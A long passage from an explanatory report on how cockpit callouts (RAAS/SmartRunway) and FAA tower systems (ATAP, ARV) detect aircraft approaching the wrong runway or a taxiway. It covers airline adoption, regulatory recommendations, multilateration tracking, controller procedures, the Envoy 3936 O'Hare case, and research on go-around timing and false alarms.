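The runway-name call seems worth having wherever an airline flies visual approaches to parallel runways. It helps much less at an airport with one runway, where it can do little more than catch an approach to a different airport. Under Honeywell's published options, an airline can't turn the call on only at selected airports, so one that wants it at Pittsburgh must also accept it everywhere else that RAAS works.

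How often the call would prevent a landing is less certain. The Pittsburgh crew missed the error with the call disabled, but we can't tell from that case what they would have done with it enabled.

### Airlines that have turned the alerts on

Southwest Airlines made the largest recent change. It signed an agreement with Honeywell in November 2024 (AIN, *Southwest Airlines Adding Honeywell SmartRunway/Landing on Boeing 737 Fleet*, 2025). Honeywell announced that by June 2025 Southwest had activated SmartRunway and SmartLanding, the successors to RAAS, on more than 700 of its Boeing 737s (Kress, *Honeywell Runway Safety Technology Selected by Southwest Airlines for Fleetwide Installation*, 2025).

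Southwest could move quickly because most of the equipment was already on the aircraft. AirlineGeeks' *Southwest Outfits Fleet With Runway Safety System to Assist Pilots* reported that the functions are already built into Honeywell's EGPWS and only need enabling. The 700 aircraft made up over 95% of the fleet, and some of the remainder needed extra equipment. A Southwest spokesperson described the training for the airline's nearly 11,000 pilots as minimal. Honeywell said airlines typically use a short memo and a video.

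Southwest had recent reasons to act, including a March 2025 incident in which one of its crews tried to take off from a taxiway at Orlando. Fox Business' *Southwest adds 'powerful' cockpit alert system to detect runway danger* quoted Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, describing the software as a way to "add more barriers to potentially bad outcomes". RAAS has an alert for the Orlando mistake. The alert sounds when an aircraft exceeds 40 knots on the ground without being aligned with a runway. But RAAS has no information about runway closures, so it could not have identified the error in another Southwest incident, a 2024 take-off from a closed runway in Portland, Maine.

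Honeywell said that the software notifies pilots when they are "directed toward the wrong runway", but its announcement did not list the callouts Southwest had enabled. That omission matters because United's aircraft at Pittsburgh also had the system, and its crew still could not have heard the runway name.

Alaska Airlines was the first customer for the technology, according to AirlineGeeks, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many airliners use it now. The FAA's committee found in 2024 that carriers had installed such varied equipment that no common baseline existed, and it asked the FAA to work with industry on a better assessment. A useful count would need to include which callouts each airline has enabled, as well as which aircraft have the software.

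### Recommendations without a requirement

The NTSB has wanted a requirement for cockpit alerts since 2018, when AIN's *NTSB seeks runway alert equipment all aircraft* reported the agency's call for them after the San Francisco incident. Its recommendations on alignment with any runway (A-18-25) and with the intended runway (A-18-26) were both still open in August 2024. By then the NTSB had closed the companion recommendation on tower systems that detect taxiway landings.

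In September 2023 the FAA asked its advisory committee how to require cockpit alerts for aircraft lined up with the wrong runway, a runway that is too short, or something that is not a runway. *FAA seeks new technology in response to uptick in close calls on runways*, from Air Freight News, described this as a first step towards a mandate. The FAA's letter to the committee cautioned that "alert technologies are only part of the solution". After a later clarification, the committee only had to make recommendations about the technologies, not explain how to require them.

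The committee still recommended a requirement for newly built large airliners but left the start date open. It argued that suitable equipment was already available for every aircraft in production. The required functions would not have to meet the FAA's formal definition of an alert, which appears to allow a simple advisory such as RAAS's runway name.

The members could not agree on a mandate for existing aircraft. The NTSB and some others supported one, but the committee noted that some older aircraft have outdated electronics and too little service life left to justify the expense. Southwest's experience weakens that objection for aircraft that already have a suitable EGPWS, but Southwest flies only 737s, and an airline with a more varied or older fleet could face much higher costs. The committee did agree that airlines would improve safety by activating functions they had installed but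 not enabled.

Any future rule would also have to cover the equipment's settings. If the FAA required the equipment but let airlines choose which callouts to use, an airline could comply and still make the choice United made. A rule could instead require a callout that names the runway, but that would remove some of the flexibility the committee wanted to keep.

The FAA does not appear to have issued such a rule in 2025 or 2026. Two aviation safety bills have advanced in Congress, but both concentrate on other hazards:

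- **The ALERT Act** responds to the 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The House Transportation Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026) records that the House passed it on 14 April 2026. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) reported a vote of 396 to 10 and said that the bill would go to negotiations with the Senate over its own ROTOR Act. A central provision requires equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast.
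- **The Runway SAFE-T Act** followed a fatal collision between an airliner and a fire truck at LaGuardia in March 2026. It cleared the Senate Commerce Committee that September, as reported by Daleo (2026), in *Bipartisan Airport Runway Safety Bill Clears Senate Committee*. The bill concerns training for drivers of airport vehicles and wider use of surface safety technology at airports.

The equipment in the ALERT Act could support Honeywell's SURF-A, which warns pilots of traffic on the runway. This is a different hazard from lining up with the wrong runway.

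## How tower systems predict where an arriving aircraft will land

The FAA runs the surveillance equipment behind tower alerts and controls its settings, so the alerts do not depend on which callouts an airline has switched on. The equipment tracks private aircraft as well as airliners and requires nothing new in the cockpit. General aviation accounts for most wrong-surface approaches, so tower alerts can protect many crews who will never have RAAS. The drawback is that the controller receives the alert and then has to warn the crew by radio.

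The FAA has two alerts of this kind. ASDE-X Taxiway Arrival Prediction (ATAP) runs on the systems that track surface traffic at large airports, and it warns of an arrival heading for a taxiway. Approach Runway Verification (ARV) runs on the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS), which tracks and displays aircraft in the air around airports. ARV can also warn of an arrival heading for the wrong runway, which ATAP cannot do.

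### Locating an aircraft from the ground

ATAP gets its data from Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X). The FAA's *Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X)* lists 35 airports that have the system, including Chicago O'Hare and Seattle-Tacoma. The FAA's *ADS-B Airport Surface Surveillance Capability (ASSC)* lists nine other sites that have a similar system, ASSC, including San Francisco and Pittsburgh. Both systems combine several sensors with different weaknesses.

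Surface movement radar scans the airport from the top of the control tower or a separate mast. It detects reflected radio signals, so it can find a vehicle that carries no electronics, but it cannot identify what it has detected. Heavy rain also reflects the signal and can fill the display with false targets.

Multilateration locates an aircraft by the signals from its transponder, the radio unit that identifies it to air traffic control. Receivers around the airport record the exact time at which each signal arrives, and a computer works out the position from the differences. The FAA's *Detailed Overview of Ground Systems* explains the geometry. Radio waves take 6.18 microseconds to travel one nautical mile. Suppose two receivers stand two miles apart:

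1. If a signal reaches both at the same moment, the aircraft is somewhere on the line that runs midway between them.
2. If the signal reaches the second receiver 6.18 microseconds after the first, the aircraft is one mile farther from the second. It could be directly between them, half a mile from the first, but many other points fit the same difference. Together these points form a curve called a hyperbola.
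3. A third receiver provides a second curve, and the aircraft is where the two curves cross.
4. A fourth receiver makes it possible to calculate height too, although the system normally uses the altitude that the transponder reports.

The timing must be precise because an error of one microsecond amounts to nearly 1,000 feet, more than the distance between some parallel runways. Receivers can take their time from GPS. If they use their own clocks, a reference transmitter at a known position sends a signal every second. The computer can calculate how far apart the signal's arrival times at the receivers should be, and it attributes any remaining difference to the clocks. The FAA gives an example from wide-area multilateration, which applies the same method over a larger region. In it, two clocks differ by 13,925 ticks of ten nanoseconds each. If uncorrected, this would make the aircraft's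 calculated distances wrong by more than 20 miles.

The third main source is Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B finds its own position by satellite and broadcasts it, along with its speed and altitude. The broadcast position is accurate as long as the aircraft's navigation equipment is working. Multilateration can also use these broadcasts, but it calculates position from their arrival times instead of the position they contain, so an error in the aircraft's GPS position doesn't affect the result.

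ASDE-X adds reports from the radar covering the surrounding airspace and flight-plan data from the terminal automation system. A processor merges all the data that appears to come from one aircraft or vehicle into a single track. The tower display shows each track as an icon on a map of the runways and taxiways.

According to the FAA, the system's coverage extends five nautical miles and it updates once a second. It can track more than 200 aircraft and vehicles at once, and should start tracking a new one within five seconds of its entering coverage. An airliner flying at 140 knots takes a little over two minutes to cover those five miles and moves 236 feet between updates. The FAA says only that ASSC coverage extends a few miles along the approach and departure paths.

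### When the track is missing or uncertain

At San Francisco in 2017, the Air Canada A320 was too far to the right for the tower's ASSC surface display and disappeared from it for about 12 seconds, as HeraldNet's *NTSB finds blind spot in SFO radar after near disaster* reported. This happened about half a mile from the start of the runway. By the time the aircraft reappeared, it was passing over the first airliner on the taxiway.

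The gap arose because the FAA had set ASSC's service volume, the block of airspace in which it displays traffic, to include the approach to the runway but not the approach to the taxiway beside it. The FAA (2020) told Congress that it had since enlarged the volume to include both. The original boundary may have suited normal traffic, but an aircraft could leave the display because it was in the wrong place. If ATAP had existed then, it could have raised an alarm before the aircraft reached the gap, but it would have had no track to analyze during those 12 seconds.

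A track can also be too uncertain to use. On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express CRJ-900 landing at LaGuardia collided with a fire truck that was crossing the runway, and both pilots died. The jet was landing on its cleared runway, so this was a runway conflict rather than a wrong-surface approach. ASDE-X gave no alert. AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) quoted the FAA as saying that the system could not form "a track of high confidence" because vehicles close together were "merging and unmerging near the runway". The truck had no transponder, so the system could track it only by radar. *NTSB Cites LaGuardia’s Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (Shepardson, 2026) says the NTSB's preliminary report also noted the missing transponder.

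An airliner on approach is normally much easier to track than a group of fire trucks, because it is well separated from other traffic and its transponder gives the ground receivers a strong signal to time. But engineers have had to work around flaws in ASDE-X tracks since the system was new. Gertz (2007), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, described known anomalies in data from a prototype at Dallas/Fort Worth. The anomalies affected runway status lights, which use the same tracks to warn pilots and drivers directly, and the laboratory wrote additional software that substantially reduced the effect.

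If ASDE-X loses both multilateration and ADS-B, it keeps running on radar alone. It is unclear how well the system can then predict a taxiway landing.

### The rules that turn a track into an alarm

Safety logic is the part of the software that predicts where each track is going and sounds an alarm if the result looks dangerous. It can raise an alert in these situations:

- Two tracks, such as an arriving aircraft and a vehicle on the runway, appear to be about to collide.
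- An aircraft is arriving at, or departing from, a closed runway.
- An aircraft is arriving at a taxiway. ATAP provides this alert.

None of these covers an approach to the wrong runway if that runway is open and empty. O'Hare had ATAP by 2020, but it could not have helped with Envoy flight 3936 in 2024, because the aircraft was lined up with a runway. Even working normally, ATAP could not help with an approach like United's at Pittsburgh either.

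The alerts also depend on settings that tower staff must maintain. The FAA's *Section 7. Safety Logic Systems Operations Supervisor/CIC Procedures* requires the supervisor or controller in charge to make sure the system has the correct runway configuration. If a runway will be unavailable for an extended period, staff should enter it as closed. If they don't, the software lacks the information to identify an arrival there as a mistake.

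Several other settings help reduce false alarms. In heavy rain, staff can select a configuration that keeps the core alerts but is less affected by radar clutter. They can use a "limited configuration" to suppress recurring false alarms. Around construction work, they can mark areas where the system should not raise an alert, and managers can exempt a real aircraft or vehicle that would probably cause a nuisance alert. These options make the alarm more credible when it sounds, but most also remove some protection.

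The tower also has to keep the map current by requesting an update 30 to 45 days before construction changes the airport's layout. With an old map, the system might treat a new runway as a taxiway and give a false alert, or give no alert when an aircraft lines up with a runway that the airport has converted to a taxiway.

Controllers are more likely than pilots with RAAS to find out when their system is not working. The supervisor must tell all operational staff the status of the safety logic, announce any change aloud and record it in the log. The checklist for each watch includes pressing a test button to confirm that the alarm sounds and is loud enough.

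### How ATAP looks for a taxiway landing

ATAP uses an arriving aircraft's flight path to predict whether it will land in the wrong place, according to AIN (2023). Such a prediction starts with the aircraft's recent positions, which give its speed and direction over the ground. The software can then extend the aircraft's path to the airport and check on a map where it leads. If it leads to a taxiway, controllers get visual and audible warnings. The FAA's *Section 6. Airport Surface Detection Procedures* then requires them to order a go-around.

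The FAA does not appear to have published the distance or height at which ATAP begins testing an arrival, how many seconds ahead it predicts, or how close to a taxiway the predicted path must come to trigger an alert. ASDE-X's coverage sets an outer limit of about five miles, but ATAP may well start testing only when the aircraft is much closer.

The calculation in the table shows why. An aircraft is over the extended centreline of its runway, but the system measures its direction one degree wrong. The last column gives the resulting sideways error in the predicted position at the start of the runway.

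| Distance to go | Time left at 140 knots | Sideways error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 129 seconds | 530 ft |
| 3 miles | 77 seconds | 318 ft |
| 2 miles | 51 seconds | 212 ft |
| 1 mile | 26 seconds | 106 ft |
| 0.5 miles | 13 seconds | 53 ft |

If a taxiway is 400 feet from the runway, a one-degree error at five miles moves the predicted landing position from the runway to well past the taxiway. At two miles, the same error moves it just over halfway to the taxiway. At one mile, the predicted position is much closer to the runway, so a warning would be more reliable, but the controller and crew would have only 26 seconds to act on it.

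Measuring direction to within a degree also takes time. Suppose the system calculates the direction from two positions, with a combined sideways error of 20 feet. If the positions are one second apart, the direction could be wrong by nearly five degrees. If they are ten seconds apart, the error falls to half a degree. A longer stretch of track therefore gives a steadier prediction, but one that changes more slowly when the aircraft turns.

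Some correct approaches don't line up with the runway until late. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) describes a procedure for parallel runways as little as 750 feet apart, in which two aircraft approach on courses that converge by 2.5 to 3 degrees. The crew on the angled course finish the approach by eye, turning to line up with their runway. If ATAP extended every path in a straight line from five miles out, it could raise nuisance alerts on approaches like these. Waiting until the aircraft is closer or storing each airport's normal approach paths would avoid most of these alerts, but it is unclear which method the FAA uses.

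ATAP needs the aircraft's path and the airport map, but not the landing clearance. No arrival should be heading for a taxiway, whichever runway it was cleared for, except during the occasional authorized landing while a runway is being repaired. Misheard clearances and late runway changes therefore don't affect the alert, but without the clearance ATAP can't detect an approach to the wrong runway.

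### From Seattle to 43 airports

ATAP started at Seattle-Tacoma in 2018, and by November 2020 the FAA listed 12 airports with the function, including Atlanta, Charlotte, Philadelphia and O'Hare. San Francisco was not among them, even though the incident there had prompted the work.

The rollout was behind schedule by then. Elsewhere in the same letter, dated 4 November 2020, the FAA gave the number of airports as ten and said it expected to reach the country's 35 busiest commercial airports by mid-2020. That passage was evidently out of date when the FAA sent the letter.

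Axios and AIN reported in March 2023 that ATAP was in place at 43 airports. The FAA's current lists of ASDE-X and ASSC sites add up to 44, and it is unclear which site lacked ATAP then or whether it has since received it. Expanding ATAP to other airports would require a surface surveillance system at each one. In 2023 the FAA was planning to test a comparable function in Omaha for airports without such a system.

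### A check inside the approach radar system

ARV avoids that limitation because it uses STARS, which already tracks arrivals at far more airports. Collins Aerospace developed ARV without a request from the FAA, according to the company's *Cutting down on close calls in air traffic control*. Its engineers started work after the San Francisco incident, and the FAA accepted the software in late 2019. ARV was in use at Lincoln, Nebraska, by autumn 2023, and the FAA announced a national rollout in March 2024.

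The company says that an airport with STARS needs no additional equipment. But the FAA has to adapt ARV to the airport's runways and procedures before controllers can use it, according to the agency's *Surface Safety Portfolio*. An airport with one runway and straight approaches should be fairly easy to set up. One with close parallel runways, crossing runways and angled approaches needs more careful rules, because an aircraft that is flying correctly can still appear lined up with the wrong surface.

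The test uses an area around each approach course that the FAA calls the Runway Normal Zone. ALPA's *FAA Deploys New Surface Safety Tool and Updates National Plan* (2024), from the Air Line Pilots Association, reproduces a diagram of it from the FAA's runway safety plan. The system monitors each arrival's track and alerts controllers if the aircraft strays from the approach course and out of the zone. In principle, the check has four steps:

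1. STARS tracks the aircraft as it joins its final approach.
2. ARV selects the zone for the runway that the aircraft should be using.
3. It compares the track with that zone.
4. If the aircraft is outside, the controller sees an alert on the display and hears an alarm.

As with ATAP, there don't seem to be public figures for the size of the zone, the height at which the test stops or the time an aircraft must spend outside before the alarm sounds. Collins Aerospace gives one example from Lincoln, where the system flagged an aircraft when it was about five miles out. At 140 knots, that would leave about two minutes before landing. The company also says that an alert a couple of miles out gives "a minute or more to react", which is true at 120 knots or less, but an airliner at 140 knots covers two miles in 51 seconds.

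The size of the zone matters most for parallel runways. If each zone started at the runway and widened by two degrees on either side, the zones for Pittsburgh's runways 28C and 28L, whose centrelines are about 1,200 feet apart, would overlap beyond 2.8 miles from the runways. An aircraft in the overlap could be heading for either runway. For an aircraft approaching runways 750 feet apart, the overlap would end 1.8 miles out. For runways 4,300 feet apart, it would end about ten miles out, early enough to cause little trouble.

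A narrower zone would distinguish between closely spaced runways sooner, but it would also raise more alarms about crews who were slightly off course and about to correct. The FAA may use a different shape or also consider the aircraft's direction. Those refinements have limited benefit while the correct and incorrect paths are still close together.

### How the assigned runway reaches ARV

To detect an approach to the wrong runway, ARV also needs the controller's runway assignment in a form that software can use. The FAA (2024) explained that after a controller clears an aircraft to land on a specific runway, ARV gives an alert if the aircraft is not aligned with that runway "as instructed". The FAA glossary also defines the alert in terms of the aircraft's "assigned landing runway". But controllers normally give the clearance by voice, and the FAA does not explain in its public descriptions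 how the assignment gets into STARS.

ARV could plausibly get the assigned runway in at least two ways. Controllers can type short notes about a flight into a field called the scratch pad, and a runway entered there could serve as the assignment, though each facility has its own rules for using the field. STARS could also have a default runway for certain arrivals, which would apply unless a controller changed it. In both cases, ARV is probably comparing the aircraft's path with a stored entry rather than with the words spoken on the radio.

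The difference would matter after a late runway change. If nobody updated the stored entry, ARV would give a nuisance alert when the crew correctly flew to the new runway and no alert when they missed the change. Garmin's cockpit check has the same two problems when the flight plan is outdated.

The nuisance alert is easier to handle in the tower, because the controller who receives it is usually the person who changed the runway. ARV also has a clear advantage over Garmin's check when the crew have programmed the wrong runway, because it uses information from outside the cockpit. It could reveal some controller mistakes too. If the stored assignment is 10C but the controller says "one zero left", a crew who obey will trigger an alert.

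### Four alerts, or three

Collins Aerospace lists four errors that ARV can detect. Each requires different information in addition to the aircraft's track:

| Alert | Additional information needed | Needs the assigned runway? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runway | The runway assigned to the aircraft | Yes |
| Closed runway | Which runways are closed | No |
| Taxiway | The airport's layout | No |
| Wrong airport | The aircraft's destination | No |

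Some airports do not have all four alerts. The FAA's *Approach Runway Verification*, an information sheet for one group of airports, lists the closed-runway, taxiway and wrong-airport alerts but not the wrong-runway alert, which is the only one of the four that depends on the controller's choice of runway.

The FAA does not explain the omission, except to say that it can adapt the alerts to an airport's surface layout and arrival routes. Close parallel runways are one likely reason, because the alert might come too late or go off too often. Frequent runway changes are another, especially if controllers would have to update an entry each time. At an airport with a single runway, the alert may rarely be needed, although an aircraft could still approach from the wrong end. Collins Aerospace gives some support to the first explanation, saying that it is concentrating on airports whose layouts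 are "conducive" to ARV and that future enhancements will allow wider use.

With only three alerts, ARV would not detect approaches like those at O'Hare and Pittsburgh, where the crews lined up with an open runway at the correct airport. The number of airports with ARV therefore cannot be used as the number with protection against wrong-runway approaches, which the FAA does not appear to have published.

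### Where ARV is in use

In March 2024, the FAA announced the first 13 ARV locations, including Austin, Lincoln, Tallahassee, Grand Rapids and several smaller airports. None of them had ASDE-X or ASSC, so ARV gave their controllers a kind of alert that was new to them.

| Date | Reported deployment |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 13 locations |
| January 2025 | 77 airports |
| September 2026 | More than 260 air traffic facilities |

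The last figure comes from the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026), in which the agency also said it had tripled the pace of deployment. The FAA had earlier set a goal of more than 500 airports. It is a little over halfway to that goal if each facility in the latest count represents one airport, but an approach control facility can serve several, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

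Approach controllers often work in a separate building called a TRACON (terminal radar approach control), and some of the towers they support have no STARS display. The FAA's *Section 6. Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* requires the TRACON to relay ARV alerts to any tower under its jurisdiction that has no display or whose display has failed. This extends ARV to smaller airports, but the alert must pass through an additional person.

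Under the same rules, a facility's manager may suspend ARV only temporarily, on some or all displays, and only if continued use would interfere with operational priorities. The manager must then report the suspension and the reason for it to a regional director. While ARV is on, no tower may silence the alarm on its display. United, by contrast, used a permanent option to turn off RAAS's runway names.

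### How ATAP and ARV differ

The two functions overlap on taxiways but have different strengths elsewhere.

| | ATAP | ARV |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on | ASDE-X or ASSC | STARS |
| Main sensors | Surface radar, multilateration, ADS-B and airport surveillance radar | Terminal radar and transponder replies |
| Surveillance coverage | About 5 miles with ASDE-X | Up to 60 miles with airport surveillance radar |
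| Update rate | Once a second with ASDE-X | No public figure for ARV |
| Detects | Arrivals at taxiways | Up to four types of error |
| Needs the clearance | No | Only for the wrong-runway alert |
| Extent | 43 airports in March 2023 | More than 260 facilities in September 2026 |

The 60-mile figure is the radar's range, not the distance at which ARV gives alerts. The wider coverage is useful mainly for approaches to the wrong airport. ASDE-X covers its own airport and the last few miles of the approach, so an aircraft lining up with a runway at another airport ten miles away would be outside its coverage. STARS can follow the aircraft to either airport.

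ASDE-X tracks an arrival down to the surface, while STARS normally stops automatically somewhere in the last mile. STARS tracking may end sooner at a smaller airport far from the radar, because the aircraft descends below the radar's coverage. It is unclear whether ARV can still test an aircraft after tracking ends. A crew that swerved towards a taxiway half a mile out might therefore trigger ATAP but not ARV.

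An airport with both systems would have two chances to catch a taxiway approach. The chances are not completely independent, because both systems rely heavily on the aircraft's transponder and ASSC takes some of its data from STARS. Only ARV can catch a wrong-runway approach, and only if the airport's version includes that alert. It is unclear how many of the 43 ATAP airports have it. Many of them have parallel runways, where the alert would be most useful and probably also hardest to set up.

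### A display without an alarm

The FAA often promotes ARV together with a third tool, the Surface Awareness Initiative, which has spread quickly to airports without ASDE-X or ASSC. It shows aircraft and vehicles on a map, much as those systems do. The FAA announced in September 2026 that it had installed 100 of the 220 planned systems and would add 44 more by the end of the year.

The Surface Awareness Initiative gives controllers only a display. The FAA's *Surface Awareness Initiative Display (SAID)* (2025), an order that took effect on 5 November 2025, requires facilities to disable any of the equipment's audible alarms or alerts. The FAA buys the displays from uAvionix, Indra and Saab. The order's wording leaves open the possibility that some models could provide alerts if the rules allowed it.

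The order describes the display as "not a decision support tool". Controllers may use it for reference, but they must confirm what it shows by looking out of the window or asking the pilot or driver. They may not issue an instruction based on the display alone.

One reason for this caution may be that the display has no surface radar and shows only traffic broadcasting its position by ADS-B. A fire truck without a transmitter would not appear. An alarm that could not detect such a truck might encourage controllers to trust an apparently empty runway, though the FAA has not given this as its reason for disabling the alerts.

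An airport that has this display but not ARV has no automatic tower warning of a wrong-surface approach. A controller might still notice an arrival lined up with a taxiway, but only if the controller is looking at the right moment, the aircraft is broadcasting, and the display's coverage at that airport extends far enough along the approach.

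## What has to happen between the alert and the go-around

After a cockpit callout or a tower alarm, the aircraft keeps descending until the pilots act. They have to hear the callout, or a controller's instruction, and decide to go around.

### Counting the seconds

At 140 knots on a 3-degree path, an airliner descends about 12.4 feet per second. RAAS can announce the runway at 750 feet, about 60 seconds before the aircraft would reach the ground. If RAAS delays the announcement to avoid the 500-foot callout, the crew hear it at 450 feet, with 36 seconds left. "Caution Taxiway" can sound between 250 and 150 feet, which leaves 20 to 12 seconds.

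No one seems to have published a measurement of how quickly airline crews react to a runway alert. Suppose the message takes roughly three seconds to play, and the pilots take another five to compare it with what they believe and push the thrust levers forward. The go-around would then begin about eight seconds after the alert starts.

The tower chain has more steps. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* separates the controller's reaction from the pilot's response and the manoeuvre itself. In a near-collision at New York's JFK airport in 2023, an American Airlines 777 crossed a runway without clearance while a Delta 737 was taking off on it. The controller cancelled the take-off five seconds after ASDE-X raised the alarm, according to the NTSB. If the radio call takes another four seconds and the crew need three to respond, the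 tower chain takes 12 seconds.

The aircraft also sinks a little after the pilots add power. On Air Canada flight 759 at San Francisco, the crew advanced the thrust levers at about 85 feet, and the aircraft sank about 26 feet more before reaching its lowest point, 59 feet, about 2.5 seconds later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. An aircraft whose engines are near idle could sink further.

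The table combines these figures. The last two columns give the lowest height the aircraft reaches before it climbs.

| Height when the alert sounds | Time to the ground | Lowest point, cockpit alert | Lowest point, tower alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 ft | 60 seconds | 625 ft | 575 ft |
| 450 ft | 36 seconds | 325 ft | 275 ft |
| 300 ft | 24 seconds | 175 ft | 125 ft |
| 250 ft | 20 seconds | 125 ft | 75 ft |
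| 150 ft | 12 seconds | 25 ft | Reaches the ground first |

A Boeing 787's tail stands about 56 feet high. A crew who hear "Caution Taxiway" at 250 feet and react promptly should pass safely over a queue of airliners, but they probably won't if a late swerve delays the alert until 150 feet.

The calculation leaves the crew no time to question the tower. The Air Canada crew were at about 300 feet when they asked about the lights they could see, and the controller answered roughly ten seconds later. A crew who asked the same question after a caution at 250 feet, and waited for the reply before going around, would be almost on the ground when the aircraft began to climb. "Caution Taxiway" is therefore useful mainly to crews who have decided in advance to go around when they hear it. A crew who hear the runway name at 750 feet have time to ask.

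### What a controller has to do

The FAA's rules for controllers are in Order JO 7110.65, currently in edition JO 7110.65BB. The list of changes in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), which took effect on 9 July, includes no change to the rule on wrong-surface approaches.

The FAA's *Arrival Procedures and Separation* requires controllers to inform the pilot and either issue an instruction or clearance at once or, if time permits, have the pilot verify the alignment first.

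The FAA introduced the rule in a notice, *Landing Clearance (Wrong Surface Landings)* (2019), which includes sample radio calls. In two, the controller orders a go-around and tells the crew they appear to be aligned with the wrong runway or a taxiway. In another, the controller tells the crew they appear to be aligned with runway 27L and clears them to land on it. A controller may therefore let an aircraft land on the wrong runway, but has to tell the crew about the misalignment.

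The FAA wrote the rule because controllers had often noticed a misaligned aircraft and done nothing, particularly when it was within a mile of the runway. Many explained that they thought it best not to issue instructions to an aircraft in a "critical phase of flight". The notice calls this inaction "unacceptable".

The controllers' worry has some basis when the aircraft is very low. An aircraft a quarter of a mile out is about 130 feet up. If the controller speaks at once, and the call and the crew's response take seven seconds, the aircraft sinks to about 15 feet before climbing. From a mile out, by the same calculation, it gets no lower than about 255 feet, which leaves ample room for a go-around. If a go-around looks more dangerous than landing, the controller can still tell the crew which runway they are approaching and clear them to land on it.

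Controllers have less discretion when a surface surveillance system raises the alarm. The FAA's *Airport Surface Detection Procedures* require them to assess the situation immediately by looking outside and at the display. If the warning is for an arrival to a taxiway, they must order a go-around. For alerts the procedures don't specifically cover, they use their judgement. ARV runs on the radar system rather than the surface system, so an ARV alert appears to fall under the general rule, which lets the controller issue a new clearance instead of ordering a go-around.

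### Envoy flight 3936

Envoy flight 3936 reached Chicago O'Hare from Norfolk, Virginia, on the afternoon of 25 September 2024, with visibility of ten miles. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024) describes repeated changes to the runway the crew expected. Before departure they planned to land on 27R, then expected 9L based on the airport's information broadcast. After air traffic control changed their arrival route, they discussed the likely runway and settled on 10R, but the approach controller assigned 10C.

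The captain, who was monitoring while the first officer flew, had loaded the ILS for 10C only as a backup to a planned visual approach. The controller told the crew to turn to a heading of 060 degrees and intercept the localizer for 10C. The crew read back 090 degrees, and the controller corrected them. They then read back 060. About 30 seconds later, the controller gave them a speed to hold and told them to contact the tower.

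FlightGlobal reported that during the four seconds when the radio was on the correct localizer frequency, the displays showed the correct course to the right of the aircraft and above it. This suggests that the aircraft had already crossed the line leading to 10C and was moving towards 10L, about 1,200 feet farther north. An aircraft approaching an eastbound course from the south on a heading of 060 degrees has the course on its left until it crosses it. The radio then changed to another frequency, and the indication was lost.

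The Embraer's crew never told air traffic control that they couldn't tune the localizer. After clearing them to land on 10C, the tower controller noticed that they were approaching 10L instead, saw no conflicting traffic and arranged for them to use 10L. Nobody told the crew about the error during the approach. The plane touched down at 15:26:25 and turned left off the runway.

Neither NTSB report mentions an automated alert in the cockpit or the tower, so the case can't count as a success or a failure for either kind of system. Later audio overwrote the cockpit voice recording, which might have shown what the pilots heard and said.

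The NTSB considered the controller's silence contrary to FAA directives and listed it as a contributing factor in its final report, reprinted in *Wrong surface or wrong airport*. The board thought a warning or instruction from the controller would likely have prevented the landing. The controller had time to make arrangements with a colleague, and a sentence to the crew would probably have taken no longer.

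The landing did no harm because 10L was free. But the crew still believed they were approaching 10C. If they had needed to go around for some other reason, they might have followed the procedure for 10C from 1,200 feet to one side of that runway, in airspace other aircraft could have been using.

In the Pittsburgh case two years earlier, the NTSB had accepted a very similar decision as good judgement, although the relevant wording of the order was the same. The Pittsburgh controller may have had less time, because the aircraft was already within about two miles when he confirmed its clearance. The NTSB also thought the error would have been hard to see from the tower, which was about a mile and a half from the runways. Those facts help explain why he noticed late and didn't order a go-around, but not why he said nothing afterwards. The O'Hare finding fits the FAA's rule better.

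### What false alarms do to the response

The 12-second estimate for the tower assumes that the controller believes the alarm. Controllers who have heard many unnecessary alarms may hesitate or stop checking alarms. The FAA's definition of a nuisance alert, reprinted in PilotsCafe's *safety logic system alerts*, includes alerts triggered by approved operations, inaccurate radar data, or aircraft whose pilots don't intend to use a runway.

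The FAA does not appear to have published nuisance rates for ATAP or ARV. Researchers have studied two older alarms more closely: the conflict alert, for aircraft getting too close together, and the minimum safe altitude warning, for aircraft flying too low. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) examined how long alerts lasted and how often and when controllers responded. They estimated that 44% of conflict alerts and 61% of low-altitude warnings were unnecessary in the facilities that handle traffic near airports. In the centres that handle traffic between airports, the figures were 62% and 91%.

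These numbers show how common unnecessary alarms were but can't show whether controllers also ignored necessary ones, because the researchers based their estimate partly on controllers' responses. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which included data from towers, has the same limitation. Most alerts in that analysis got no response, but many were very brief and may have ended before anyone needed to act.

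Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested the effect more directly. They used radar tracks to classify 497 conflict alerts as true or false and to see whether the aircraft then changed course. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true alerts less often or more slowly, as they would have if false alarms had worn down their trust. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves and used the alarm as a backup.

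In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert helped them watch for other traffic. As the system became more prone to false alerts, the students complied with it less and did better at the tracking task, apparently because they trusted the alerts less and shifted their attention to tracking. Airline crews have more training and much more at stake, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

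Because wrong-surface approaches are so rare, alerts for them could easily have a higher proportion of false alarms than the conflict alerts Wickens and colleagues studied. A system that raised one false alarm in every 10,000 correct approaches would produce about 16 false alarms for each real error. For half its alerts to be correct, it could raise a false alarm only about once in 156,000 correct approaches.

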